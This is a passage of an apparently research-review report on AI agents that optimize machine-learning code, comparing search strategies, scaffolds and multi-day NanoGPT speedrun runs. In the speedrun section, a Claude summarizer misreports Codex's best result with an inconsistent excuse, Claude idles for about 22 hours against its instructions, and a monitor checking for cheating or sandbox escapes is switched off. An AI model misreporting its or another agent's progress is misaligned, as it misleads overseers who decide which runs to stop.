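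Toledo and colleagues measured how much this lowered the medal rate. If the agents had used the hidden test score to pick their final program, the medal rate would have risen by 9 to 13 points, depending on the agent. The choice of final program accounted for the whole loss in tree and evolutionary search and more than 60 percent of it in greedy search, where the rest came from following misleading scores during the search. Submitting the three programs with the best validation scores and counting the best of them would have gained about 10 points.

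The problem became worse in longer, 90-hour runs. AIDE's medal rate levelled off, greedy search with the new operators peaked at about 53 percent and then declined, and tree search began to decline after about 50 hours. Validation scores kept rising throughout, so the agents seemed to be improving when they were not. Toledo and colleagues called this overfitting, meaning that the programs had adapted to the validation data instead of the task.

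Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested that explanation in *AIRA2*, using a successor system from many of the same researchers at Meta. They first reproduced the decline with agents that scored their own programs. Then they had the scaffold split the data once, use the same split for every program, and score the programs itself with answers hidden from the agents. They used one part of the data to guide the search and held back another until the end to pick the final program.

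The decline disappeared. Choosing the final program with the data that guided the search gave nearly the same results as choosing it with the untouched data, whereas overfitting should have made them clearly worse. Most of the harm must therefore have come from inconsistent or faulty scoring rather than from memorizing the validation data. In one case, a bug gave a program a perfect validation score, so no later program could beat it.

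This result also casts doubt on the 2025 comparison of search rules, which found that advanced search brings no benefit. Hambardzumyan and colleagues now describe that finding as confounded by evaluation noise. A rule that explores more widely depends on scores to identify promising branches, so noisy scores could easily hide its advantage.

The NanoGPT speedrun is less exposed to this problem because the scaffold measures the training time itself and the validation text is fixed. Its results still vary with the random seed.

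### Fresh starts or continued search?

AIRA2 uses evolutionary search with eight workers, each with its own GPU. Each worker is a small agent that can run code, read the errors and try again before it submits a program, whereas most operators prompt the model only once. Hambardzumyan and colleagues tested the system on 30 MLE-bench competitions of mixed difficulty, removing one part at a time.

The scores below are percentile ranks, so a score of 70 means the agent's program would beat about 70 percent of the human entries. All rows except the last use Gemini 3.0 Pro.

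| Version | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system, eight GPUs | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Fresh starts instead of evolution, eight GPUs | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| Evolution on one GPU | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |
| Single-prompt operators | 54.4 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Agents score their own programs | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Full system with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.7 | 81.5 | 83.1 |

The version with fresh starts is a form of flat search, in which each worker starts from scratch after every submission and the scaffold keeps the best program. It improved quickly at first but gained only about one point between the first day and the third, while the full system gained four. After 72 hours, fresh starts on eight GPUs scored barely higher than building on earlier programs with one GPU.

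The same table lets us compare many short attempts with one long search, because eight GPUs running for three hours use as much computing as one GPU running for 24 hours. With that budget, fresh starts on eight GPUs scored 54.7, a single evolving search scored 56.8, and eight workers that shared their programs scored 59.9. The standard errors are almost four points, so the order is uncertain. With a budget this small, splitting the time seems to make little difference, and fresh starts fall clearly behind only later.

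This fits the speedrun results fairly well. Zhao and colleagues gave each search 20 attempts, which may have been too few to show a difference between the variants. But the tests also differ in that an attempt in AIRA2 includes the worker's own debugging, and the model is about a year newer.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues also found the reverse of Toledo and colleagues' ranking, with search helping more than operators. Replacing single-prompt operators with small agents added only 2 to 6 points, and the benefit shrank over time because the evolutionary search could pass error messages on to the next attempt. Continued search added 5 to 11 points, and this benefit grew. One likely reason for the reversal is the better scoring. Another is that Toledo and colleagues improved the operators' prompts, while Hambardzumyan and colleagues gave the operators more steps.

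Upgrading the model added about 10 points after 24 hours and 7 after 72, similar to the gain from continued search. Reliable scoring added more than either, about 20 points after 72 hours.

A better model does not necessarily make an old scaffold perform well. *MARS* (2026) reports that moving AIDE from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro raised its medal rate on MLE-bench only from 15.6 to 17.8 percent, while its share of valid submissions fell from 69 to 56 percent. Other scaffolds got much better results with the newer model. Among the published results that Hambardzumyan and colleagues collected, agents with Gemini 3 Pro and one GPU ranged from the 40th percentile (the system from Toledo and colleagues' study) to the 70th (FM-Agent 2.0).

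That 30-point range can't measure the effect of search, because the scaffolds differ in many ways besides search. According to a review in *ScienceFlow* (2026), for example, the agent MLE-STAR looks for recent methods on the web before it writes any code, and tests which parts of a program matter before it changes them. The agent ML-Master combines a form of tree search with memories from related attempts. Both change the information the model receives as well as which program it works on.

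### One line of work or a tree?

*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that use tree search with agents that follow a single line of work, on 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. The tasks include predicting molecular properties, forecasting time series and answering questions. Agents get a problem, a dataset and a measure of success, but no starting code. Each run had 24 hours and one GPU, and every agent had at least ten runs per task.

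Lupidi and colleagues used three scaffolds. The first allows a single attempt. The second is a greedy tree search that uses the operators from Toledo and colleagues. The third, ReAct, is a loop in which the model follows one line of work and chooses its next action at each step, as in a coding harness. They call the tree scaffold "parallel" because it keeps several candidate programs, although it doesn't necessarily run them at the same time.

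Greedy tree search did best in most cases and clearly beat the single attempt. This shows that more attempts help, but the tree itself may not help, since flat search with the same number of attempts might have done equally well. Results were mixed between the tree and ReAct, which follows a single line of work. GPT-4o did better with the tree, and Meta's Code World Model with ReAct.

Lupidi and colleagues gave the two scaffolds similar time limits and computing resources, but the scaffolds came from different software packages and differed in their prompts and tools as well as their search methods. The models they tested were also well behind the best available in early 2026. Just over half of all runs ended with a valid submission, so the scores partly measure whether an agent could produce a file in the right format.

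On four of the 20 tasks, at least one run beat the best published result, and greedy search produced the winning program each time. One of these tasks was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The published method trained one language model and reached 90.5 percent accuracy. An agent with the open model gpt-oss-120b trained two models, plus a simpler third one to combine their answers, and reached 93.1 percent. Combining models this way is standard in Kaggle competitions, so the result is better evidence of persistent engineering than of a new idea.

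### When greedy search is enough

*FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, May 2026) is the most controlled comparison of search strategies so far. It gave six research agents the same model, GPT-5.4, and the same code editor, scoring and budget of 100 experiments. In 18 tasks, the agents had to improve existing research code on problems such as privacy, fairness and learning from few examples. The score is the improvement on hidden test data as a share of the measure's full range, so raising accuracy from 70 to 80 percent would score 0.10.

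| Agent | Search strategy | Mean improvement |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Tree search in four stages, with a journal | 0.193 |
| Autoresearch | Greedy, one program at a time | 0.192 |
| AIDE | Greedy tree search with debugging | 0.178 |
| OpenEvolve | Evolutionary search | 0.151 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Separate lines of work from a list of ideas | 0.132 |
| AIRA | Monte Carlo tree search | 0.132 |

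Karpathy's Autoresearch has the simplest rule of the six. It keeps a change if the validation score improves and otherwise undoes it. It still scored within 0.001 of the most elaborate agent. The Monte Carlo tree search that had done best in Toledo and colleagues' work tied for last.

Two tasks account for most of the gap between Autoresearch and AIRA. Autoresearch gained 0.575 on a privacy task and 0.375 on a task about learning new things without forgetting old ones, while AIRA gained 0.011 and 0.072. Without these two tasks, the average gains are 0.157 for Autoresearch and 0.143 for AIRA. AIRA still has the lowest win rate in head-to-head comparisons, which give every task equal weight, so its poor result doesn't depend entirely on these two tasks. But Zou and colleagues removed each agent's own editor and supporting tools to make the comparison fair, which may have hurt some agents more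 than others.

They suggest that the best strategy depends on how often a small change helps. Greedy search improves a program quickly when many small changes help, but it gets stuck when most changes fail, because it discards every program that isn't an immediate improvement, including those that could lead to better ones. When they divided the tasks this way, Autoresearch came first on those where changes often helped and sixth on the others.

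To test the idea, Zou and colleagues built an agent that searches greedily until its score stops improving, then continues from several of the best earlier programs in turn. It averaged 0.208, higher than the other six agents. The lead is small, and they tested the agent on the same 18 tasks that had led them to the idea, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

Trying a wide variety of programs did not predict success. Across the 324 runs, the correlation between the variety of an agent's programs and its final improvement was 0.01. The correlation between token use and final improvement was also close to zero. Agents that found their first improvement early tended to finish higher. In an earlier version of the benchmark, *FML-bench* (2025), which had only eight tasks, more varied exploration was associated with better results. The later test deserves more weight because it has more tasks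 and uses the same model and editor for every agent.

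## How much do tools, memory and instructions add to what the model can do alone?

On several recent coding tests, a scaffold with only a shell scores within a few points of the best commercial products using the same model. Well-chosen tools and lessons from earlier runs can add a few more points, but a badly matched scaffold can lower a model's score by 20 points.

A language model can't run code without a scaffold, so the closest practical baseline for what it can do alone is a minimal scaffold such as mini-SWE-agent, which has a single shell tool.

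### One model in many scaffolds

Guo and colleagues collected published scores on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, six scaffolds scored between 33.6 and 53.6 percent. With Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, from 2025, three open-source scaffolds scored between 73.2 and 77.6 percent. The gap between the highest and lowest scores fell from 20 points to 4.4. This suggests that scaffolds matter less as models improve, perhaps because a stronger model needs less help to find the right file or notice that an edit failed.

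But the two ranges are weak evidence for this. The 33.6 percent comes from a run dated June 2024, when only the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet existed, and at least some of the other runs used the October update. Without the June run, the range is 49.0 to 53.6 percent, or 4.6 points, which is almost the same as for Opus. The Opus range also mixes two models, because the lowest score is from Opus 4 and the other two are from Opus 4.5. Even the thinking setting matters when differences are this small, since Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent scored 76.8 percent with extended thinking and 74.4 percent at medium effort.

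Comparing the same two scaffolds across models is more informative. The table uses Guo and colleagues' figures for mini-SWE-agent and for SWE-agent with additional editing tools. The last column shows the share of mini-SWE-agent's failures that the fuller scaffold removed.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent with tools | Difference | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | 63.2% | 10.4 points | 22% |
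| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9% | 72.4% | 7.5 points | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6% | 73.2% | 5.6 points | 17% |

The scaffold's benefit in points nearly halves, but a model that already solves two thirds of the problems has fewer failures for a scaffold to fix. As a share of those failures, the benefit falls only slightly. The scores come from different sources and may involve different settings, so even this small decline may not be real.

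Larger scaffolds don't reliably score higher. With Opus 4.5, the much larger OpenHands scaffold solved only four more of the 500 problems than mini-SWE-agent. Changing the model made a much bigger difference. Switching from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.7 raised mini-SWE-agent's score from 52.8 percent to 82.0 percent, which is higher than the 80.9 percent Anthropic reported for Opus 4.5 in its own scaffold.

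### Where scaffolds still matter a lot

Terminal-Bench 2 gives less support to the idea that the effect is shrinking. In its 89 tasks, an agent works through a command line, for example by installing software, reading logs and editing files, and a test script checks the result. Guo and colleagues compared entries on the public leaderboard that use the same model.

| Model | Lowest score | Highest score | Range |
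|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33.9% (mini-SWE-agent) | 49.6% (Codex) | 15.7 points |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 64.7% (Terminus 2) | 78.4% (SageAgent) | 13.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.0% (Claude Code) | 76.4% (Meta-Harness) | 18.4 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.4% (Gemini CLI) | 80.2% (TongAgents) | 20.8 points |

Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's highest and lowest scores was 13.6 points. Scores for the newer models in the table vary across scaffolds about as much as GPT-5's do. Model upgrades had a larger effect than scaffold changes. In the Terminus 2 scaffold, moving from GPT-5 to GPT-5.3 Codex raised the score from 35.2 to 64.7 percent.

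These ranges probably overstate the effect of a typical change of scaffold. The gap between the best and worst entries grows with the number of entries, and teams that submit to a leaderboard have often tuned their scaffold for that test. Claude Code and Gemini CLI, which are general products, both come last here with their own companies' models. But Claude Code nearly doubled Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, so a scaffold's rank on one benchmark is a poor guide to its rank on another.

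Some of the better scaffolds also use far more computation. With Opus 4.6, the model read a median of 755,000 input tokens per attempt in Meta-Harness and 79,400 in Terminus 2. Meta-Harness ran out of time in 8 percent of attempts and Terminus 2 in 18 percent. Since the leaderboard counts a timeout as a failure, fewer timeouts could account for much of the 13.5-point gap between them.

### Adding one part at a time

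Comparisons between whole scaffolds can't show which part made the difference. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Harness Engineering*, tested the parts separately. They first had agents build a scaffold for Terminal-Bench 2, starting from one with only a shell. The system works in rounds:

1. A coding agent attempts all 89 tasks, at least twice each.
2. A debugging agent reads the transcripts and writes a report on why each task succeeded or failed.
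3. A third agent edits the scaffold's files and predicts which tasks each edit will fix or break.
4. After the next round of attempts, the system compares the predictions with the results and undoes the edits that didn't work.

All three agents used GPT-5.4 at high effort, so no stronger model contributed. Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7 to 77.0 percent.

The researchers then put one finished part at a time back into the original shell-only scaffold. *Middleware* means code that intervenes at certain points in the agent's loop, such as when the model tries to finish.

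| Part added | What it contains | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A shell | 69.7% | – |
| Long-term memory | Twelve lessons about cases the agent had got wrong | 75.3% | +5.6 |
| Tools | A 1,364-line shell tool that shows hints from files near each command | 73.0% | +3.3 |
| Middleware | A forced check before the agent can finish | 71.9% | +2.2 |
| System prompt | 79 lines of general working rules | 67.4% | −2.3 |
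| All four | | 77.0% | +7.3 |

The three gains add up to 11.1 points, but the full scaffold gained only 7.3. Lin and colleagues attribute the difference to steps wasted on repeated checks, since the memory, the middleware and the prompt each push the model to recheck its work. On the 30 hardest tasks, the agent scored 63.3 percent with the memory alone and 53.3 percent with the full scaffold.

These differences are small for a test of only 89 tasks. One task is worth 1.1 points, so the four changes amount to about five, three, two and minus two tasks. Suppose the model's success is a coin flip on 30 of the tasks and the other 59 always turn out the same way. The number of solved tasks would then have a standard deviation of √(30 × 0.25) ≈ 2.7 between runs, which is about as large as most of these effects. The scores for the single parts all correspond to whole numbers of tasks, even within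 each difficulty group, so each version may have had only one attempt per task. The ranking of the parts could easily change if the test were repeated.

The scaffold's lessons also came from the same tasks used to score it. When Lin and colleagues moved it unchanged to SWE-bench Verified, it solved 75.6 percent of the 500 problems, against 75.2 percent for the shell-only version. That is a difference of two problems, though the scaffold used 12 percent fewer tokens. On Terminal-Bench, it helped every other model they tried, adding 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 6.3 for Qwen 3.6 Plus. Lin and colleagues suggest that models with more room to improve rely more on the scaffold, but the weakest model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gained only 5.1 points.

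Instructions can still matter. The twelve lessons in the memory are also text for the model to read, and they produced the largest gain. They describe particular mistakes, while the system prompt gives general advice, so how specific the text is may matter more than where the scaffold stores it. ACE, another system in the same comparison, collects written advice and adds it to the prompt. It scored 68.9 percent on Terminal-Bench, slightly below the shell-only version, and on SWE-bench Verified it used 29 percent more tokens without solving more problems.

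The same experiment shows that a scaffold can also lower a model's score. With GPT-5.4, the shell-only version beat two scaffolds designed by people, Terminus-2 at 62.9 percent and OpenCode at 47.2 percent. OpenCode scored 22.5 points below the shell, a loss three times as large as the best scaffold's gain. Codex did only slightly better than the shell, at 71.9 percent. (Barbaste and colleagues cite this figure as Lin and colleagues' own result on SWE-bench Verified, but Lin and colleagues report it as Codex's score on Terminal-Bench.)

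Harmful changes are also hard to predict. When the agent that edited the scaffold predicted that an edit would fix a task, it was right 34 percent of the time, five times better than chance. But it foresaw only 11 percent of the tasks its edits broke, so adding a plausible part without measuring the result can easily do harm.

### Commercial harnesses against a minimal one

*PHYSDESIGNBENCH* (Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test on difficult work. Agents design optical components and circuits, such as a chip that separates light of different wavelengths. An agent edits Python code and design files, and can test its design in a simulator up to 40 times in two hours. A separate program then rebuilds the final design and scores it from 0 to 100. A score of 50 means the design matches a reference value, and a design that breaks a physical or manufacturing rule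 gets zero. As in the NanoGPT speedrun, the agent has to improve a measured result through slow experiments.

Momeni and colleagues ran two current models on the 16 open-ended design tasks, both in their usual commercial harness and in mini-SWE-agent. They ran each of the four combinations once per task, for 64 runs in total.

| Model | Scaffold | Mean score | Valid designs | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
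| GPT-6.1 Sol | Codex | 39.3 | 14 of 16 | 21.2 million |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | mini-SWE-agent | 37.9 | 13 of 16 | 7.9 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 31.6 | 11 of 16 | 21.9 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | mini-SWE-agent | 34.1 | 12 of 16 | 13.6 million |

The minimal scaffold did slightly worse with one model, using 63 percent fewer tokens, and slightly better with the other, using 38 percent fewer. The scores on the individual tasks imply a standard error of about five points for each comparison, so the test could have missed an effect of up to ten points in either direction. Even an effect that large would be modest compared with the spread among the 11 combinations of model and scaffold in the main experiment, which scored between 6 and 51 on the same tasks.

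Results on single tasks changed much more. On a four-channel wavelength splitter, Sonnet scored 13 in Claude Code and 80 in mini-SWE-agent. On the eight-channel version, it scored 34 in Claude Code and zero in mini-SWE-agent. Momeni and colleagues also ran Sonnet in Claude Code three times on every task. Its scores on the eight-channel splitter were 34, 12 and zero, so the apparent harm from mini-SWE-agent is within the ordinary variation between identical runs. On the four-channel splitter, its scores were 13, 8 and 34, all far below 80. Mini-SWE-agent may have helped on that task, or the 80 may have come from a lucky run.

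METR reached a similar conclusion on its own tasks. It measures an agent's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the agent completes half of the time. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that neither product seemed to outperform METR's default scaffolds with Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. One default is a simple ReAct loop, and the other, Triframe, consults an advisor agent before every action.

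*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that METR's scaffold is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, and that much of the recent progress in real work came from those products rather than from better models. In a reply, a commenter who appears to be from METR says that METR has tested both products, and accepts that its time horizons have wide error margins, mostly because of uncertainty about the tasks.

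When two scaffolds are tested on the same tasks, most of the uncertainty about those tasks affects both scores alike, so METR would probably have noticed a very large advantage for either scaffold. But a time horizon measures unattended work with a clear end. A programmer using a scaffold such as Claude Code also benefits from permission controls, a good interface and the ability to interrupt, none of which would raise a benchmark score.

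### Two harnesses on the NanoGPT speedrun

One useful pair of runs compares harnesses on training code itself. On the optimizer track, where fewer training steps are better, Prime Intellect ran the model Kimi K3 in the harness kimi-code and in its own prime-agent. Prime Intellect designed prime-agent for long sessions. It keeps past information in variables that the model can look up later, lets the model rewrite its own prompts, skills and memory, and can start helper agents that stay available throughout the run.

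| Kimi K3 in | After 24 hours | Final result | Length of run | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prime-agent | 3,125 steps | 2,930 steps | 3.6 days | 112 million |
| kimi-code | 3,135 steps | 2,974 steps | 5.1 days | 682 million |

The two agents both started from 3,290 steps and were ten steps apart after a day, so they had made nearly the same progress. Over the same period, the best runs of different models ranged from 3,010 to 3,240 steps, which makes the choice of model look far more important.

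Prime-agent's final result was 44 steps better, and it used about a sixth of the tokens and less time. Better memory might explain the 44-step gap, which appeared only later in the run. But the table lists only the best run for each combination, so the gap is weak evidence without knowing how much results vary between identical runs. Prime Intellect also labels only the prime-agent run "serial era", so the conditions may have changed between the two runs. Several paired runs of equal length would be much better evidence.

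### What the extra parts cost

A larger scaffold can change what a task costs even when it doesn't change the result. Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, gave seven scaffolds one small job in an online code repository. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit it, open a request to merge it and count the files in a folder. The researchers checked the repository afterwards instead of relying on the agent's report.

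They originally wanted to compare two ways of giving a model tools. One is a command line, where the model relies on its existing knowledge of programs such as Git. The other is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard through which an outside service supplies a list of its operations. Their MCP server offered 44 tools. A model retains nothing between requests, so the scaffold must resend all 44 descriptions with every request, and the model's operator pays for them each time.

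The choice of scaffold had a clearer effect than the choice between MCP and the command line. Two minimal scaffolds, pi and Tau, completed every run and were 5 to 28 times cheaper than the other five, even when no scaffold had an MCP server attached. With a small 27-billion-parameter model, the cost varied 139-fold between scaffolds, though the model completed the job in all of them.

These ratios shouldn't be read as differences in ability, because the job was easy enough for a small model and required no research judgement. Most configurations had only one run. The prices also count repeated text at the full rate, although providers usually charge less for text they have recently processed, so the real bills would differ less. The study does show that a scaffold can use a lot of tokens on a simple job without improving the outcome. In an experiment that lasts days, those tokens could be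 used for more attempts.

### Do scaffolds cap what a model can do?

Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *ReCreate* that scaffolds designed by people limit performance. They compared five of the best open-source scaffolds, all using GPT-4o, on the 300 problems of SWE-bench Lite. Only 52 problems were solved by all five scaffolds, while 184 were solved by at least one. The best scaffold solved 147. They conclude that the model could also have solved the 37 problems that only other scaffolds solved, and that the best scaffold limited it.

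But a language model doesn't give the same answer every time, so repeated runs of a single scaffold would also solve different problems. Suppose one scaffold always solves 45 of the 300 problems, solves another 144 half of the time and never solves the rest. Each run would solve 117 problems on average. Over five runs, it would solve about 184 at least once and about 50 every time. These totals, all from one scaffold, are almost the same as Hao and colleagues'.

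Chance doesn't explain all of the differences in the data, and the best scaffold was almost certainly better than the other four. It solved 147 problems, while the others solved between 102 and 119 each. In the made-up example, a run with 147 would be five standard deviations above average. Real agents are probably also less random than those in the example, which treats nearly half of the problems as coin flips. But without repeated runs, we can't tell how many of the 37 missed problems needed a different scaffold and how many needed only another try.

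Momeni and colleagues' results allow a small version of the missing test, which compares changing the scaffold with repeating runs in the same one. In three identical runs in Claude Code, Sonnet produced valid designs on 11, 12 and 12 of the 16 tasks, and on 13 tasks in at least one run. Combining the first of those runs with the run in mini-SWE-agent gives the same 13 tasks, so changing the scaffold added no tasks that repeated runs didn't. With 16 tasks and one model, this is hardly conclusive, and a valid design may still perform badly.

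However, a user gets all 184 solutions only by knowing which of the five answers to each problem is right, and in bug fixing, the tests that decide this are hidden. Running several scaffolds and keeping the best result is much easier on tasks with a measured score, such as training time. For a fair comparison, the best single scaffold should get the same number of runs.

Better scaffolds can still help. Hao and colleagues built a system that reads a task agent's transcripts and rewrites the agent's prompts, tools and memory. With GPT-5 mini doing the tasks, the new scaffolds averaged 66.2 percent across 13 sets of problems, compared with 60.1 percent for the best scaffold designed by people. The score rose from 64.5 to 77.0 percent on problems with the numerical library NumPy, but on real bugs in the Django and SymPy projects, the new scaffolds solved just four more problems out of 266.

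Some useful changes were very simple. Agents sometimes committed their edits too early and then submitted an empty patch. Telling one agent to inspect its patch before finishing raised its success rate by over two percentage points. The model could already fix those bugs, and the instruction helped it submit the fixes.

But Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model than GPT-5 mini, wrote the new scaffolds. When GPT-5 mini rewrote the scaffolds itself, they did not beat the human designs in most areas. The gain therefore depended on Opus's ability to diagnose failures and turn them into advice and tools for a weaker model, so it partly reflects the contribution of a second model and can't all be credited to the scaffold.

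## How far do agents get when they improve training code for days?

How far an agent gets in several days seems to depend mainly on the model and on how many easy improvements are left. In August 2026, the best agent on the optimizer track of the NanoGPT speedrun worked for almost nine days without internet access and closed 82 percent of the gap between a tuned baseline and the human record. A month earlier, agents with older models had gained at most about 1.5 percent on the wall-clock track, where contestants had already been improving the script for almost two years.

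### Two agents with access to the public records

Prime Intellect ran its first experiment for two weeks in spring 2026, with Opus 4.7 in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Both agents could read the contest's past records and the code contestants were proposing at the time. They made about 10,000 training runs, using around 14,000 GPU-hours. If each run used all eight GPUs of a machine, it took about ten minutes on average.

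The agents worked in sessions. Partway through the first, each wrote down its best directions for the other. The table shows how many training steps each agent's best script needed to reach the target loss, so lower is better.

| Session | Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | GPT-5.5 in Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First, before the exchange | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| First, after the exchange | – | 3,205 |
| Second | 3,040 | 3,037 |
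| Third | 2,930 | 2,950 |

Both agents beat the human record, which was 2,990 steps at the time. Claude beat it by 60 steps, or 2 percent. But the agents relied heavily on other people's work. After the second session, human contestants had moved ahead of both agents, and in the third session the agents built on a contestant's public submission. Codex also depended on Claude. It reached only 3,296 steps by itself and made most of its later progress after receiving Claude's findings.

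Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions once it had started. Claude found Contra-Muon, a variant of the Muon optimizer that became part of its best script, only because the team restarted Claude after it had stopped working and the new session downloaded the latest submissions.

Claude often stopped working and asked for directions. In the first session, it sat idle for about 22 hours after deciding that it had run out of options, although its instructions told it to start a research helper instead. Codex almost never stopped, but it could spend hours adjusting the same few settings. It also ended some training runs before the learning rate had come down. The loss usually falls quickly in that last phase, so a script that looks bad halfway through may still finish well.

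People intervened about 100 times, mostly to check what the agents were doing. At least one intervention changed the outcome. The agents had misinterpreted their goal as getting below 3,500 steps, and the team had to explain that they should keep improving on each new record. The results therefore show what two agents can do with occasional supervision, and probably overstate what they would have done alone.

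Both agents tended to add parts to their scripts without checking whether the old ones still helped. The team had them test this by *pruning*, or removing one part at a time and training again. Pruning took up only about 5 percent of all runs, but a thorough round on Claude's last script removed parts that had been making it worse and saved around 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

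Prime Intellect used another copy of Claude to summarize the agents' progress, and one summary gave Codex's best result as 3,027 steps when Codex had already reached 2,949. Claude's stated reason was that Codex hadn't yet saved that script to version control, but the same summary counted unsaved scripts for Opus. People who follow a long experiment through such summaries could easily stop the wrong run.

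### Eighteen models without the internet

For the August experiment, Prime Intellect removed internet access, partly because it suspected that the earlier agents had focused too much on existing submissions. Each agent had a machine with eight H200 GPUs and ran in a sandbox that could connect only to the model's own service. The agent started with a training script for the ordinary Muon optimizer and was told that a better method existed, but not what it was.

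The rulebook defines which parts of the script an agent may edit, what counts as a record and how to use the GPUs. To claim a record, the agent runs a command that trains its script eight times and saves the exact code and all eight losses. A program that the agent can't edit then accepts or rejects the claim. At first, a language model also audited every run once an hour. The team switched this monitor off after hundreds of reports with no sign of cheating or sandbox escapes.

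The score is the share of the gap to the human record that an agent closes:

share closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

The starting script needs 3,290 steps, and the lowest number any contestant had claimed by August was 2,600. Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps, which closed 564 steps of that 690-step gap, or 81.7 percent.

The two ends of this scale follow slightly different standards. The contest accepted the starting script at 3,250 steps, and the stricter eight-run check added 40. The human record was a claim under the contest's rules. If it also needed 40 more steps to pass the stricter check, Fable 5 would have closed 87 percent of the gap (564 of 650 steps).

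The table lists some of the best runs from Prime Intellect's results page.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Final steps | Share closed | Days | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 81.7% | 8.7 | 811 |
| Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 53.6% | 2.9 | 292 |
| Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39.4% | 3.0 | 427 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 35.9% | 6.1 | 963 |
| Grok 4.5 | 3,160 | 3,120 | 24.6% | 2.7 | 399 |
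| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12.3% | 1.1 | 189 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8.1% | 1.1 | 185 |

Fable 5 made half of its progress in the first day and needed almost eight more days for the other half. Its progress slowed but didn't stop, unlike that of o1 in PaperBench in 2025, which came mostly in the first hour. Running more experiments doesn't by itself explain Fable 5's lead, since GPT-5.6 Sol ran more than Fable 5 and finished 316 steps behind it, and Opus 5 came second with fewer than 300 experiments.

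GPT-5.5's spring and August results give a rough idea of how much the public records helped. It got down to 2,950 steps in the spring, when it had the records and Claude's findings, but only to 3,234 in August, when it had neither. The August run was far shorter, so the difference can't all be due to missing information.

Fable 5 needed 204 fewer steps than the best agent from the spring, although it had no internet access. It may have learned some of the relevant methods from papers in its training data. None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method, and everything in the winning scripts resembled published work.

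### How much of an improvement is luck?

Many of the improvements agents look for are smaller than the seed noise on this track, which has a standard deviation of about 0.0013 per run. Because of this noise, the eight-run check requires an average loss below 3.27859 instead of 3.28, so a script with a true average of 3.28 passes by luck only about once in a thousand tries.

With only one run, such a script would get below 3.27859 about one time in seven. Picking the best of several runs makes the problem worse. The best of ten draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations better than the mean, so the best of ten runs of the same script will have a loss about 1.54 × 0.0013 ≈ 0.002 below the script's mean. An agent that kept this run would record a loss of about 3.278 and count it as a pass, without having improved anything.

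The number of runs has to be fixed in advance for a similar reason. An agent that can keep adding runs and stop as soon as the average looks good will pass by luck much more often than once in a thousand tries.

Noise also means that choosing between two versions of a script takes many runs. The table covers the case where one version really is better by 0.001 and every run uses a different seed.

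| Runs of each version | Chance that the better version looks worse |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 3 | 17% |
| 8 | 6% |

Comparing two versions with eight runs each takes 16 runs. If each of the 811 experiments Fable 5 ran in almost nine days was a single run, that total would have been enough for only about 50 such comparisons. An agent therefore has to choose which results to check with repeated runs.

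Losses vary much less between training runs that share a seed, so comparing two versions on the same seed can reveal a smaller improvement with the same amount of compute. Prime Intellect deliberately left this method out of the rulebook. Agents discovered the smaller variation in 42 of about 100 runs, and several redesigned their tests around it.

The rulebook's noise estimate was also slightly too high. Agents measured the noise themselves in 62 runs, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. Measuring it probably helped, though stronger models may simply be more likely to measure it and to do everything else well.

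An agent that tries hundreds of versions on the same fixed seeds may keep some that help only on those seeds. Rerunning the final scripts on new seeds would show how much of the gain remains.

Results also vary by chance between runs of the same agent. Two runs of the same model in the same scaffold were typically about 54 steps apart after 24 hours. Fable 5 led Opus 5 by only 35 steps at that point, so their order could easily be due to chance. Fable 5's lead of 224 steps over GPT-5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

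Prime Intellect started at least three runs of most models and continued the best one after a day. If the 54 steps are an average difference and the results follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs would be about 40 steps ahead of a typical run. The table therefore shows what a model can do when someone picks its most promising attempt. This is a fair way to use an agent, but a single run would probably do worse. The runs also differed greatly in length, and the team was still running some of the models when it published the results.

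### What the best runs did differently

Almost all the models found the same useful ideas. They limited the size of the weights and of each update, kept the learning rate high for longer, and averaged the weights near the end of training. According to Prime Intellect, the strong runs differed mostly in how the models tested these ideas and what they did with the results.

Weaker agents often dropped a whole family of methods after one bad run on one seed. Some treated a crash in their own code as evidence against the idea. Grok 4.5 twice dropped row normalization, a useful method, because of its own scaling bugs. Weaker agents also threw away small gains that didn't pass the eight-run check by themselves. Three changes that each lower the loss by 0.0005 would look like noise separately, but together they could lower it by 0.0015, which is more than the check's margin.

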